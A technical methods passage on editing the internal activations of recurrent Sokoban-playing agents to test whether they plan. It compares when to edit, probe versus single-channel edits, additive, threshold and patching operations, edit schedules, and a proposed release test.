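These results do not identify a best layer for all edits. A reasonable procedure is to try each layer on a small set of pilot levels, choose one, and then run the main experiment on different levels. Trying all three layers on the main levels and reporting only the best result will overstate the success rate.

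### The moment within the tick

Where in a tick the experimenter makes an edit determines when it can first affect a move. Take one channel at one square of layer 3, during the last tick before the agent acts. Suppose the old cell state is 0.2, and f = 0.5, i · j = 0.1 and o = 0.8. Without an edit, the update gives:

    c_new = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2
    h_new = 0.8 · tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.16

The experimenter wants to add 1 to the cell state and can do so at three points:

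- **Before the update.** The old cell state becomes 1.2, so c_new is 0.7 and h_new is about 0.48. The policy reads the changed h in the same tick.
- **After c_new but before h_new.** The forget gate does not reduce the addition, so c_new is 1.2 and h_new is about 0.67. The policy again reads the changed h in the same tick.
- **After h_new.** The policy reads the unedited value of 0.16, so the edit can't affect this move. It enters the computation at the first tick of the next step, where h would be about 0.48 if the gates had the same values.

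The gates do not take the old c as input, so editing c does not change the gates of its own layer in that tick. Those gates can change on the next tick, once the edit has altered h.

Editing the state after h_new is computed is equivalent to editing it before the next tick's update. But if the edit follows the last tick of a step, the agent makes another move under the old plan before the edit takes effect. That move may change the board, and the edited entry may no longer make sense. Every such edit would also count as a failure under a score that compares it with the move just made, even if it works on the next move.

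Because o can be negative, adding to c sometimes lowers h. The same vector can therefore raise h at one square and lower it at another.

An edit to h between two ticks first acts through the gates, since the next update computes a new h. An edit to layer 3's h after the last tick, but before it reaches the policy, acts on the policy directly. If such an edit changed the move, it would show that the policy responds to those values, but not that the network used them to plan.

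The choice among the three ticks also matters, because some channels represent different things at different ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues count layers from zero, so their label L2H27 means channel 27 of h in layer 3. This channel marks the agent's position at the first tick and represents the next action "left" at the last. The other next-action channels have similar timing. Those at the agent's square become strongly active at the second tick, and those that feed into the policy do so at the third. An edit to a path channel after the second tick is therefore probably too late to affect the current move.

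The published descriptions do not give the exact position of the edit. In the pseudocode for their shortcut experiments, Bush and colleagues add the vectors to c once per step, but they do not specify whether this happens before or after the network computes h. For the Cutoff levels, they specify only that they repeat the edit at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) give a formula for their edit but no position within the tick. Neither group's code has been checked for the position, so the three cases above describe only what each group may have done. A new experiment should report the tick and whether the edit comes before or after the computation of h.

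### Probe directions or single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An edit along the probe's vector changes every channel in proportion to its weight, so part of the edit can be wasted on those channels.

Suppose a probe reads two channels, with a weight of 0.8 on a path channel and 0.6 on a channel that follows the plan without influencing it. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.8 to the path channel and 0.6 to the other. The path channel then contributes 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 of the increase and the other channel contributes 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, so more than a third of the apparent change in plan would have no effect on the agent's behaviour.

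The evidence that this happens in the real network is indirect. The researchers point to the lower success rates of probe edits, but those rates probably come from different levels. A direct test would set the existing probe's weights outside the path channels to zero, rescale the rest and repeat the edit on the same saved states. If the correlated channels cause the failures, the success rate should rise.

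Probe edits can also miss channels that carry the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their 2024 probes with an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to zero. When several channels carry nearly the same information, a probe trained this way tends to use a few and ignore the others. The Taufeeque network has six channels for pushing a box to the right. A probe might predict well from two of them, and an edit along its vector would then leave the old plan in the other four.

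Editing channels directly avoids both problems if the labels are complete and correct. Labeling channels by hand is laborious. Taufeeque and colleagues later built an automatic method that labels a channel if its AUC for some future movement is above 0.95. Its labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels with an F1 of 73.7%, so an experimenter who relies on it in a new network will probably miss some channels and mislabel others. Even the complete set of 30 single-direction channels excludes the 29 that combine several directions, and these can retain the old plan.

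To change a push in the Taufeeque network, it makes more sense to edit the box channels than the agent-movement channels. The agent-movement channels copy the parts of the box plan where the agent will push, and add the walks between pushes. For example, the agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. If an experimenter edits only the agent's movement during a push, the network may copy the old direction back from the box plan.

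### Signs and offsets

A channel's label does not specify what number to write or where to write it. According to the channel descriptions, at least seven of the 20 box-movement channels, including L1H17, represent a planned move with a negative activation. Raising L1H17 at a square would therefore weaken a planned downward push instead of adding one.

The position is a similar trap. The activations of many channels are shifted relative to the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each shift by trying displacements of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that fitted best. By their estimates, 71 of the 96 channels have a shift, nearly always of one square up, left or both. The six box-right channels show what this means in practice:

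| Channels | Where to write "push right" for a box at row 5, column 5 |
|---|---|
| L0H9, L1H15 | Row 5, column 5 |
| L0H17, L1H13, L2H9 | Row 4, column 5 |
| L2H15 | Row 4, column 4 |

Rows are numbered from the top. An experimenter who writes to row 5, column 5 in all six channels will put four of the entries at the wrong square. The edit may then fail even if the network uses its plan.

The published offsets also need checking. For channel L1H13, the table of estimates gives a shift of one square up, but the informal description gives one square left. The researchers say they inspected the estimated offsets for all 96 channels and found them accurate, so the table is probably more reliable. Viewing the channel while the network runs on a simple level with one box would show which offset is correct.

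The offsets also affect probe edits. A probe that reads one square takes every channel's value from the same position, so in shifted channels it reads information about a neighbouring square, and an edit based on the probe changes that information. It is unclear how far this applies to the Bush network. The Taufeeque network's encoder has 4×4 kernels, which have no central square and may have encouraged the shifts. The Bush network uses 3×3 kernels throughout, and its probes improved little when given a 3×3 patch instead of one square. This suggests that its plan is better aligned with the board, though individual channels could still be shifted.

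### Short-term and long-term channels

Seven of the 20 box-movement channels in the Taufeeque network are long-term: one for up, three for down, one for left and two for right. Only one of the ten agent-movement channels is long-term. Editing only the box-movement channels or only the agent-movement channels can leave the two sets encoding contradictory plans.

When the short-term channel for one direction is strongly active at a square, it suppresses the short-term channels for the other directions there. The long-term channels are not involved in this suppression, which is how they can store a later push. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this at a square where one box will move right first and another will move down later. The long-term down channel keeps sending a signal to the short-term down channel, but the short-term right channel blocks it. Once the agent has pushed the first box right,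 the block disappears and the short-term down channel becomes active.

The same process could undo an edit. Suppose the network plans to push a box down 15 steps from now, and an experimenter writes "right" only into the short-term channels at the box's square. The edit blocks "down" while it lasts, but when the experimenter stops, the long-term channel can fill the short-term one with "down" again. The agent would seem to have considered the new plan and rejected it, although the edit never removed the old one.

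If the experimenter edits only the long-term channels, a push that is due soon remains in the short-term channels, and the agent will probably make it as planned. A test that scores only the next move would then count the edit as a failure, even if it changed the later plan.

In one of the researchers' experiments, long-term and short-term channels responded differently to the same edit. When a planned route runs into a wall, a negative activation at the obstacle spreads back along the route and weakens it. The researchers took transitions from 512 levels where this seemed to be happening and made the negative value positive. The neighbouring part of the plan kept its strength in 85.1 ± 5.0% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9 ± 3.3% in short-term channels. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

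To replace a planned push, an experimenter should therefore write the new direction into both kinds of channel and remove the old direction from both. To add a second, later push at the same square, the experimenter should change only the long-term channels. Each direction has to be checked separately, because after the first push the long-term entry fades for down, left and right, but not for up.

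### One square or a whole route

An edit at one square tests whether the network builds the rest of the route itself, but leaves the old plan in place at every other square. Bush and colleagues added a direction at zero to three squares on the long route. Editing more squares raised the success rate when the edits were weak and lowered it when they were strong. They suggest that several strong additions together push the state too far from what the network normally produces.

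Leaving out the NEVER entries on the short route reduced the success rate in both sets of levels, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut levels. In the Bush network, redirecting the agent therefore seems to depend heavily on closing the old route, while redirecting a box seems to depend more on a new direction at the box.

The number of squares edited can also decide which of two routes the network keeps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) built a level with one box and two routes to its target, of 13 and 7 squares. They wrote both into the starting state, leaving the last two squares of each blank. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one. When they left three squares blank on the longer route and two on the shorter, it kept the shorter one. On this level, the network favoured the route closer to completion, whatever its length.

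An experimenter can therefore make a poor route more likely to win by writing more of its squares. But this leaves less for the network to plan, so a short edit that the network extends by itself is stronger evidence.

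## Adding a vector, setting a value or copying a state

Published edits to an agent's activations either add a fixed vector, raise a reading to a target value, or erase a channel and let the network recompute it. An experimenter could also copy activations from another moment of play. These methods leave different amounts of the old plan in place, so they can give different results at the same square of the same level.

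### Adding a fixed vector

Bush and colleagues take the probe's vector w for the class they want, such as "push right", and add it to the cell state g at the chosen square:

    g' = g + αw

In their main experiments α is 1, and in further tests they vary it. The edit changes the probe's reading for the class, w · g, to

    w · g' = w · g + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. The reading rises by α‖w‖² whatever it was before, and if the experimenter repeats the edit, the additions can accumulate.

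A fixed addition may be too small where the network strongly favours another direction. In the Taufeeque network, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so an addition that leaves the new direction slightly weaker than the old one may disappear within a few ticks, even though a slightly larger addition would have made the new direction replace the old one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also found that the "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels, which decides ties between equally good routes. An addition large enough to establish "down" may therefore be too small for "right".

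The size of the edit also depends on the length of the probe's vector, which has little to do with the plan. Doubling every weight in a probe without a constant term would not change how the probe classifies any square, but adding its vector would then change the activations twice as much.

Additive edits do have some advantages. They move every state by the same amount in the same direction, so a comparison vector of equal size is easy to construct. They also preserve differences between states. If the reading for "push right" was higher in one state than in another, it is still higher by the same amount after the edit.

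### Raising the reading to a target

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) instead choose the reading they want and move the state only as far as necessary. With h for all the activations that the probe reads (in their case, both the cell state and the output) and p for the probe's vector, the edit is

    h' = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here α is the target reading and not a multiplier. If the reading is already at or above α, nothing changes.

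The formula gives the smallest change that reaches the target. A change d raises the reading by p · d = ‖p‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and p, so a change of a given length raises the reading most when it points along p. The smallest sufficient change therefore points along p and has length (α − h · p) / ‖p‖.

Suppose a probe reads two channels with p = (3, 4), so that ‖p‖² = 25, and the target is 30. The table compares this threshold edit with simply adding p. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Real values of the output h lie between −1 and 1.)

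| Reading before | Reading after adding p | Length of that change | Reading after threshold edit | Length of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| −40 | −15 | 5 | 30 | 14 |
| 60 | 85 | 5 | 60 | 0 |

When the reading starts at 5, the two edits are identical. When it starts at −40, adding p leaves it negative, while the threshold edit reaches the target with a change almost three times as long as p. The smallest change that reaches the target can therefore be large, and it is largest where the existing state is furthest from the new plan. Papers that use threshold edits should report their lengths, because two edits with the same α can disturb the network by very different amounts.

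For a single channel, p is 1 at that channel and 0 elsewhere, and the formula reduces to h' = max(h, α). In a channel that represents a planned push with a negative activation, the equivalent is h' = min(h, −α).

The threshold edit only raises readings. To weaken a planned push, an experimenter can use the reverse version, which lowers any reading above a chosen level β to β:

    h' = h − p · max(0, h · p − β) / ‖p‖²

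Both versions remove some information. In the table, readings of 5 and −40 both become 30, so if the size of the reading encoded how strongly the network favoured a move, the edit erases that information.

"Smallest" also refers to ordinary distance, which treats a change of 1 in any channel as equally large. Suppose the first channel in the example normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Adding (3, 4) then moves the second channel by 40 standard deviations. An alternative is to measure distance relative to how the activations normally vary. If Σ is their covariance matrix, the smallest change by that measure is

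    h' = h + Σp · max(0, α − h · p) / (pᵀΣp)

If the two channels vary independently, raising the reading from 5 to 30 this way adds about (8.2, 0.1). The second channel now moves by about one standard deviation, but the first moves by eight, so the edit is still far outside ordinary variation. Neither group reports using this version.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) changed the sign of activations at obstacles, which replaces a value without requiring a target value and keeps the magnitude the network produced. On one 20×20 level, the unedited network extended a route backwards from the target, ran into a wall, retreated and found a valid route. With the sign changed at the wall, it planned a route through the wall. Setting a value can therefore leave the network with an impossible plan, which later updates do not always repair.

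### Replacing one direction with another

Raising a direction probe's reading for "up" does not necessarily lower its readings for the other four classes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) therefore set the chosen direction's reading to α and the other four to 0.

If the class vectors are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero), the experimenter can correct each reading separately. Otherwise every correction changes the other readings too. Suppose the vector for "up" is (3, 4), the vector for "left" is (5, 0), and the state is (3, −1). The target readings are 30 for "up" and 0 for "left".

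| Procedure | Resulting state | "Up" reading | "Left" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, −1) | 5 | 15 |
| Set "up" to 30, then "left" to 0 | (0, 3) | 12 | 0 |
| Calculate both corrections from the original state and add them | (3, 3) | 21 | 15 |
| Solve for both readings together | (0, 7.5) | 30 | 0 |

Only the joint solution reaches both targets. To calculate it for any number of classes, put the class vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the target readings in a vector t. The smallest change that gives every class its target is then

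    h' = h + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(t − Wh)

The inverse does not exist if one class vector is a linear combination of the others. For example, multinomial logistic regression with the common L2 penalty produces class vectors that add up to zero, so the five readings also add up to zero, and no state can have a reading of 30 for "up" and 0 for the rest. The pseudo-inverse gives the closest possible readings, 24 for "up" and −6 for each of the others. This makes little difference to the probe's choice of class, which depends on comparing readings, because the gap is still 30.

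The 2024 paper gives the formula for one vector and reports setting the other readings to 0, but does not specify whether the researchers solved for all five together. If they corrected the readings one at a time, the final reading for the chosen direction may have been well below the α they report. Their released code should show which they did. Anyone can also calculate WWᵀ from the trained probes, which are stored as scikit-learn classifiers in *learned-planner*, a public repository from FAR AI, where the researchers work. If the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are close to zero, the two methods give similar results. This is possible because the L1 penalty leaves many of the probes' weights at zero, and two class vectors that use different channels are orthogonal.

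Setting the other readings to 0 has two smaller problems. First, it raises any negative reading, so a direction the probe had rated very unlikely becomes less unlikely. Setting only the positive readings to 0 avoids this. Second, scikit-learn's classifiers normally add a constant to each class's score, which the edit formula omits, so a reading of 0 may still favour one class over another.

### Do hard levels need the threshold edit?

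Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) write that their operation "is required to observe causal effects" on the hard Boxoban levels. They contrast it with the additive edit of Bush and colleagues, which had been tested only on handcrafted levels. The claim is plausible because states from hard levels probably have a wide range of starting readings, and a fixed addition large enough for the most resistant states will overshoot in others.

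However, the paper reports scores only for the threshold edit, so it doesn't compare the two edits under the same conditions. Besides using a different formula, Bush and colleagues edited c in one layer of their own network and added one class vector at a time, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited both c and h and also set the competing directions to 0. If the additive edit did fail on hard levels, the cause might be the fixed size of the added vector, the competing directions left in place or the part of the state that was edited.

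To separate the first two causes, an experimenter could test four edits on the same saved states. Each edit would either add a fixed vector or set the reading to a target value, with or without setting the competing directions to 0. All four should act on the same activations, and the experimenter should choose the best strength for each separately. Otherwise the additive edit might perform worse only because its strength was poorly chosen.

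The threshold edit does not guarantee an effect either. After most edits with the agent-direction probe, the agent kept its original move, even though the edit should have changed the probe's output to the new direction.

### Erasing a channel and letting the network recompute it

Some experiments remove a plan without writing a new one. The simplest way is to set a channel to zero at every square. However, this may be unusual for that channel, so the network may fail because of the strange input rather than the missing plan. Replacing the channel with its average has a similar problem, since the average of many different plans may not resemble any of them.

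Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) compared the path channels with the others by a method they call single-step cache ablation, which works as follows:

1. Take the state from before the previous step and set the chosen channels to zero.
2. Run the network on the previous observation, so that it recomputes those channels from the board and from the channels that were not erased.
3. Use the recomputed values in place of the ones the channels would normally carry into the current step.

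The chosen channels then contain what the network can work out in one step, but lose anything that only they had stored from earlier steps. The researchers expect this to keep activations closer to those in training, because the network itself produces the new values. This is reasonable for each channel, since channels have had little time to store anything at the start of every level. It is less clear for the whole state late in a level, when newly computed channels are combined with others that have developed over many steps. The paper does not measure how unusual these combinations are.

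The network would solve about 33% of medium-difficulty levels with all 59 path channels ablated (a 57.6% relative loss), about 45% with 37 random path channels ablated (a 41.3% loss), and about 69% with the 37 non-path channels ablated (a 10.5% loss).

The other 37 channels may matter more than the 10.5% loss suggests. Some of them mark targets, boxes or the agent, whose positions the network can recompute from the observation. The ablation measures only how much the network depends on remembering a channel's content, so ablating a channel that is essential within each step may cause almost no loss. Duplicate channels also lower the measured loss. When the researchers erased 37 of the path channels, the other 22 still held parts of the plan, from which the network could rebuild some of what was missing. This may be why the loss was smaller than when they erased all 59.

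A lower solve rate also doesn't show what any entry in the plan means. To test that, the experimenter has to write a particular direction into the plan and see whether the agent pushes that way. The experimenter could combine the two methods by erasing the old entry with the cache ablation and then adding the new one, so that the old entry would interfere less.

### Copying activations from another moment

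Another way to obtain realistic values is to copy them from a donor, a moment at which the unedited network holds the desired plan. Researchers who study language models call this activation patching. For a chosen set A of channels and squares, the edited state is

    s' = donor's values in A, recipient's values everywhere else

The copied values have all occurred together, including any that a probe or channel label leaves out. Within A, copying also preserves the strengths of the activations and the relation between long-term and short-term channels. An experimenter who sets channels by hand has to get each of these right separately.

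A copied state also includes information unrelated to the plan under test. If the donor comes from a different level, its state contains the positions of that level's boxes, walls and targets, as well as the donor's next action. At the next tick, the recipient's observation conflicts with the copied state. In the Taufeeque network, the signal from the observed position of the agent or a box often has the opposite sign to the plan entries at that square, which deletes moves from the plan once the agent has made them. With a donor from a different level, the network would delete entries at the positions of the recipient's agent and boxes and leave those at the donor's positions in place.

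A donor with the same board avoids most of this. However, if the whole recurrent state is copied, an agent that always picks its highest-scoring action will repeat exactly what the donor did when given the same observation. Because that result is guaranteed, it can't show which activations carry the plan, whereas copying only part of the state can.

When the Taufeeque network paces in a circle, the board is exactly the same at the start and the end, so these two moments make a suitable pair. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. On hard levels, the number of squares with a planned box move grew by about two per step during cycles, so the plan at the end often differs from the plan at the start.

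An experimenter could copy the path channels from the agent's state at the end of a cycle into its state at the start, leaving the other 37 channels unchanged. If the path channels carry the improved plan, the agent should often skip the cycle and go straight to the next push. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level removed about 75% of early cycles, which suggests that the agent paces less once its plan is ready. Copying only the other 37 channels should have a much smaller effect.

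A donor state can also come from a slightly changed board. In one of Bush and colleagues' shortcut levels, an experimenter could block the short route with a wall, let the agent form a plan for the long route, and copy that plan into the level without the wall. The state at squares near the wall may record that the route is blocked, so the copy should leave out those squares. Otherwise the agent might take the long route because it remembers the wall, even if the copied plan had no effect.

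No published experiment on these agents appears to have copied activations from another episode or moment. The closest case is a level in which Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) started the network with two partly completed routes, but they do not explain how they produced those activations. Copying also can't entirely replace adding a vector or setting a value, because it can supply only plans that the network forms by itself. To test a plan that the network would never choose, an experimenter still has to use one of those other operations.

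The choice of operation depends on the question:

| Operation | Question it can answer | Use in these networks |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | Does behaviour change when the reading for a direction rises by a fixed amount? | Bush network |
| Raise one reading to a target | Does behaviour change once the reading reaches a chosen level, whatever it was before? | Taufeeque network, together with setting the other directions to 0 |
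| Set all directions jointly | Does the agent follow a new direction when the probe no longer reads the old one? | Taufeeque network, if the researchers solved for the readings together |
| Replace with an average | Does the network need the information that varies between levels and moments? | Taufeeque network |
| Erase and recompute | Does the network need what these channels remember from earlier steps? | Taufeeque network |
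| Copy selected activations | Are these activations enough to transfer a plan that the network formed itself? | None published |

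## Deciding how often to repeat the edit

An experimenter can apply an edit once or keep applying it while the agent plays. After a single edit, the network can remove the new plan, keep it or extend it. Repeating the edit constantly leaves the old plan little time to return. The same vector at the same squares can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how often the experimenter applies it.

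### Four schedules

| Schedule | What a success can show | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Once | The effect outlasts the edit | The edit was too weak, it faded before it could matter, or the network replaced it |
| Every tick | The activations influence behaviour while the experimenter maintains them | They have little influence, or the repeated edit disrupts the network |
| Every step | The agent follows the new entry although the network has three ticks to change it before each move | The network removes the entry within three ticks |
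| Until the agent makes the planned move | The edit can bring about that move, and the agent may continue the route without help | The agent never makes the move, so the edit continues to the end of the episode |

Only a single edit, or a repeated edit that stops early enough, can show that the network has adopted the new plan. Editing at every tick is the best test of whether the activations influence behaviour at all, because it gives the network the least opportunity to undo the change.

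Editing until the agent makes the planned move avoids writing outdated instructions, but the number of edits then depends on what the agent does. An agent that makes the move on its third step receives three edits, while one that ignores the edit may receive 50. This can distort a comparison with random vectors, because a random vector that doesn't produce the move is applied for the whole episode and has more opportunity to disrupt the agent. To prevent this, the experimenter can count the edits the main vector needed on each level and apply the random vector the same number of times on that level.

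### How an addition fades or builds up

In the simplest case, the edit adds δ to one value of the cell state c, and all gates stay as they would have been without the edit. The new content i · j is then the same in the edited and unedited runs, so each tick multiplies the difference between the runs by f, leaving f³δ after a step of three ticks.

If the experimenter adds δ before every step, the remainders of earlier additions pile up. Just after the latest addition, the total is

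    δ + f³δ + f⁶δ + … → δ / (1 − f³)

With an addition at every tick, the same sum has f in place of f³ and approaches δ / (1 − f). Two values of f show how much the result can vary:

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Left one step after a single addition | 0.125δ | 0.729δ |
| Limit when adding δ every step | 1.14δ | 3.7δ |
| Limit when adding δ every tick | 2δ | 10δ |

When the edit is added at every step, its strength is close to its limit from the start if f = 0.5. If f = 0.9, it reaches 61% of the limit after three additions and 96% after ten, so the edit is much stronger late in the episode than at the beginning.

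The same α therefore gives different edit strengths under different schedules. Editing every tick builds up to 1 + f + f² times as much as editing every step, or 2.7 times at f = 0.9. Bush and colleagues edited every step in their shortcut levels and every tick in their Cutoff levels, so the best α for one set is a poor guide to the best α for the other.

Build-up also affects what happens after editing stops. Suppose that δ = 1, f = 0.9 and the cell state is otherwise near zero. The additions build up to about 10 if the experimenter edits on every tick, and to about 3.7 if the experimenter edits once per three-tick step. During editing, the output h = o · tanh(c) is almost the same under both schedules, because tanh(3.7) and tanh(10) both round to 1.00. After the last edit, the total of 10 takes 22 ticks (more than seven steps) to fall below 1, while the total of 3.7 takes 13 ticks. An agent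 that keeps to the new route for a few steps after the last edit may only be responding to what is left of the additions.

A replacement edit does not build up in this way, since it adds only what is missing. If the target reading is 30 and the network's updates have left it at 18, the next edit adds 12. These corrections are worth recording, because if they shrink towards zero over several steps, the network is increasingly maintaining the entry without help, whereas if they stay large, the experimenter is maintaining it. However, some of the reading always survives by direct carry-over, so the corrections are informative only when compared with what f alone would preserve.

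Researchers can measure the relevant f in an unedited run, at the squares they plan to edit. The Taufeeque network's training code initially adds 1 to the forget gate's input, so f is near 0.73 before any learning, but the trained values can differ between channels, squares and ticks.

How often to repeat the edit depends on the number of ticks per step too. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per step, so editing every tick is the same as editing every step. At f = 0.9, a single addition in that agent keeps 90% of its size after one step. In the DRC(1,9) that Bush and colleagues studied, which has nine ticks per step, it keeps 39%.

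### Why the network departs from this arithmetic

An edit that changes h also changes the gates at the next tick. In the Taufeeque network, this effect matters more than direct carry-over because most information passes between steps through h. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced three processes that can strengthen or remove an entry in the plan.

#### Path extension

Some of the network's convolutional weights, called plan extension kernels, carry a path channel's activation from one square to the next on the route. They extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Linear kernels continue a route in the same direction, while turn kernels change its direction at the next square. The linear kernels have larger weights, so the network usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

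An edited entry can grow stronger after the experimenter stops repeating the edit. If the edit writes "push right" at one square, the forward kernel promotes "push right" at the next square, and the backward kernel can then reinforce the first entry from the second. An entry that leads into a wall or contradicts its neighbours gets less support and is more likely to fade.

How long a plan persists depends on the recurrent weights that update the cell state, as experiments on boards larger than the training levels show. On a 40×40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 made the activations last longer, and the agent solved the level. In a family of zigzag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15×15 to 25×25. But with a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.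 Stronger persistence can thus prevent the network from revising a bad plan. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, whereas its appendix gives 1.2.)

#### Winner-takes-all

By the end of training, the connections from short-term direction channels to themselves had an average weight of about 0.5, and those between channels for different directions averaged about −0.2, so channels for different directions suppress one another.

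A simple model shows why a small difference in strength can decide whether an edit lasts. Let a be the activation for the new direction and b the activation for the old one, and suppose that each tick changes them as follows:

    a_new = 0.8a − 0.3b
    b_new = 0.8b − 0.3a

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates from the network. The difference a − b grows by a factor of 1.1 at each tick, while the sum a + b halves. If b is 1 and an edit sets a to 1.1, the new direction is ahead and its lead grows. If the edit sets a to 0.9, the old direction stays ahead, and after six ticks a is below zero. Direct carry-over would have preserved the same fraction of both edits.

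A repeated edit can succeed in this model where a single one fails. Three ticks after the edit that set a to 0.9, a has fallen to 0.05 and b to 0.19. Adding another 0.9 to a then puts the new direction far ahead, and no further edits are needed. If the experimenter keeps editing anyway, the results look the same as they would if the plan needed constant renewal, and the experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by stopping the edits.

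In the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

#### Deletion of executed moves

As the agent carries out its plan, each new observation deletes the move the agent has just made, so the plan loses moves from its front.

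An edited entry is no longer needed once the agent has made the corresponding move, so a measure of persistence should include only moves still to come. If the experimenter keeps writing the entry after the move, the edit conflicts with the observation, and the plan contains an instruction for a box that is no longer there.

### How the published experiments scheduled their edits

In the shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues kept marking the short route as NEVER until the episode ended, but stopped writing the direction once the agent made the first move of the long route. In further tests, they wrote directions at up to three squares and stopped all of these edits once the agent passed the first square.

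The main shortcut results include no period without edits, so the success rate could be high even if the agent would have returned to the short route as soon as the edits stopped. The results support the view that the edited activations influence behavior as a plan would, since the agent had to work out most of the long route itself, but they don't show whether the agent adopted that route as its own plan.

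Their tests without the NEVER vectors come closer, because all editing stopped once the agent had made the first move of the long route, and the agent had to solve the rest of the level without help. The success rate fell much less in Box-Shortcut levels than in Agent-Shortcut levels, which might mean that the network adopts edited box routes more readily than edited agent paths.

But by the time the editing stops, the long route may be the better one from the board's current state. After pushing a box one square to the right, the agent is standing to the left of the box. To undo the push, it has to walk around to the right side, which takes at least four moves, and then push the box back. If the long route was only a few steps longer to begin with, continuing is now the better choice, and an agent with no memory of the edited plan would also continue.

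The experiments on ordinary Boxoban levels provide even less evidence about whether edits persist. Taufeeque and colleagues scored only the next action, so an edit that vanished immediately afterwards still counted as a success.

### What happened when the editing stopped

The most direct evidence about what happens when the edits stop comes from custom levels in an appendix to Taufeeque and colleagues (2024). In a nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to guide the agent for four steps, and it followed the edited route. On the fifth step they made no edit, and the agent computed a shorter route and left the edited one. They report that this was typical after edits towards a worse plan, but they do not say how many cases they tried.

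By contrast, in the level with two equally good paths, editing with the agent-direction probe on the first step was enough. The unedited agent walked three steps along the right-hand path, returned to the start and took the left-hand path. The edited agent followed the chosen path without turning back.

These results suggest that an edited plan lasts if it is as good as the alternative and disappears if it is worse. However, the two levels also differ in the probe, the number of edited steps and the kind of plan. In the level with equal paths, the unedited agent tried both paths within a few steps, so the edit did not have to replace a settled plan. A small push toward one path may have been enough.

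### Two explanations for leaving the edited route

One explanation is that the edited route never became the network's plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that contradictory information remained at the squares they did not edit. On this view, the agent in the nearly empty level responded to four separate edits, and once the edits stopped, the rest of the state determined what it did.

The other explanation is that the network adopted the edited plan and then found a better one. A working planner should do this, and Bush and colleagues show similar behavior without editing the network's activations. They let the agent plan a route around a wall and then removed a square of the wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of their five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. They suggest that the agent may represent some routes as complete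 and stop searching for alternatives.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give some reason to favour the first explanation. They found that path channels in the Taufeeque network do not encode route length. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the other. A longer route that is already complete should also suppress its rivals. So if the four edited steps had produced a complete new plan, that plan should have been harder to displace than the 2024 results suggest.

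This argument is not conclusive. The same paper reports that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network forms, for reasons the authors could not explain. In the nearly empty level, the agent had moved four times before the editing stopped, so its new position alone might have changed the plan. The wall examples also show that the Bush network, at least, sometimes replaces a route it formed without interference.

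### A release test

In a release test, the experimenter stops repeating the edit and records whether the agent keeps the edited plan. To distinguish between the two explanations, the test should include some alternative routes that are as good as the original and some that are worse. If the network adopts edited plans and then improves on them, the agent should usually keep the equally good routes and sometimes drop the worse ones. If the network never adopts edited plans, the agent should drop both kinds of route.

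The costs have to be equal when the editing stops, and not just at the start. Suppose that one path to a square is d steps longer than another, and that the agent has already walked k steps along the longer one. If it has to retrace its steps to reach the shorter path, the remaining difference is

    d − 2k

With d = 4, the two paths are equally long after two steps, and the edited path is shorter after three. From that point, an agent that stays on the edited path provides no evidence that it remembers the edit.

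The experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the agent still while editing. Both groups did this to give their agents extra time to compute: the network receives the same observation repeatedly, and the agent does not move. A test could run as follows:

1. Choose levels on which the unedited agent reliably takes one route. The alternative should be equally long on some levels and two, four or eight steps longer on others. (Two paths between the same squares always differ by an even number of steps.)
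2. Keep the agent still for four steps and write the alternative route with a replacement edit, which does not build up.
3. Stop editing and keep the agent still for another ten steps. Read the plan after each of the 30 ticks.
4. Let the agent play, and record its route and the order and direction of its box pushes.

Ten steps are enough to shrink direct carry-over at f = 0.9 to 4% of its original size. The total of 14 steps is also below 16, the point after which Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw the benefit of extra computation begin to decline.

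Probe readings of the plan are most useful at squares the experimenter never edited. At an edited square, a probe will read the new direction as long as part of the edit survives, whether or not the network uses it. If the new route spreads to unedited squares and connects the box to the target, the network must have extended it.

| Equal routes | Worse routes | Plan after release | Most likely explanation |
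|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps them | Agent often drops them | The new route is complete, and a better one later replaces it | The network adopted the plan and improved on it |
| Agent drops them | Agent drops them | The old route is still present at unedited squares, and the new one does not spread | The network never adopted the plan |
| Agent keeps them | Agent keeps them | The new route stays complete | The network adopted the plan and did not find or prefer a better one |

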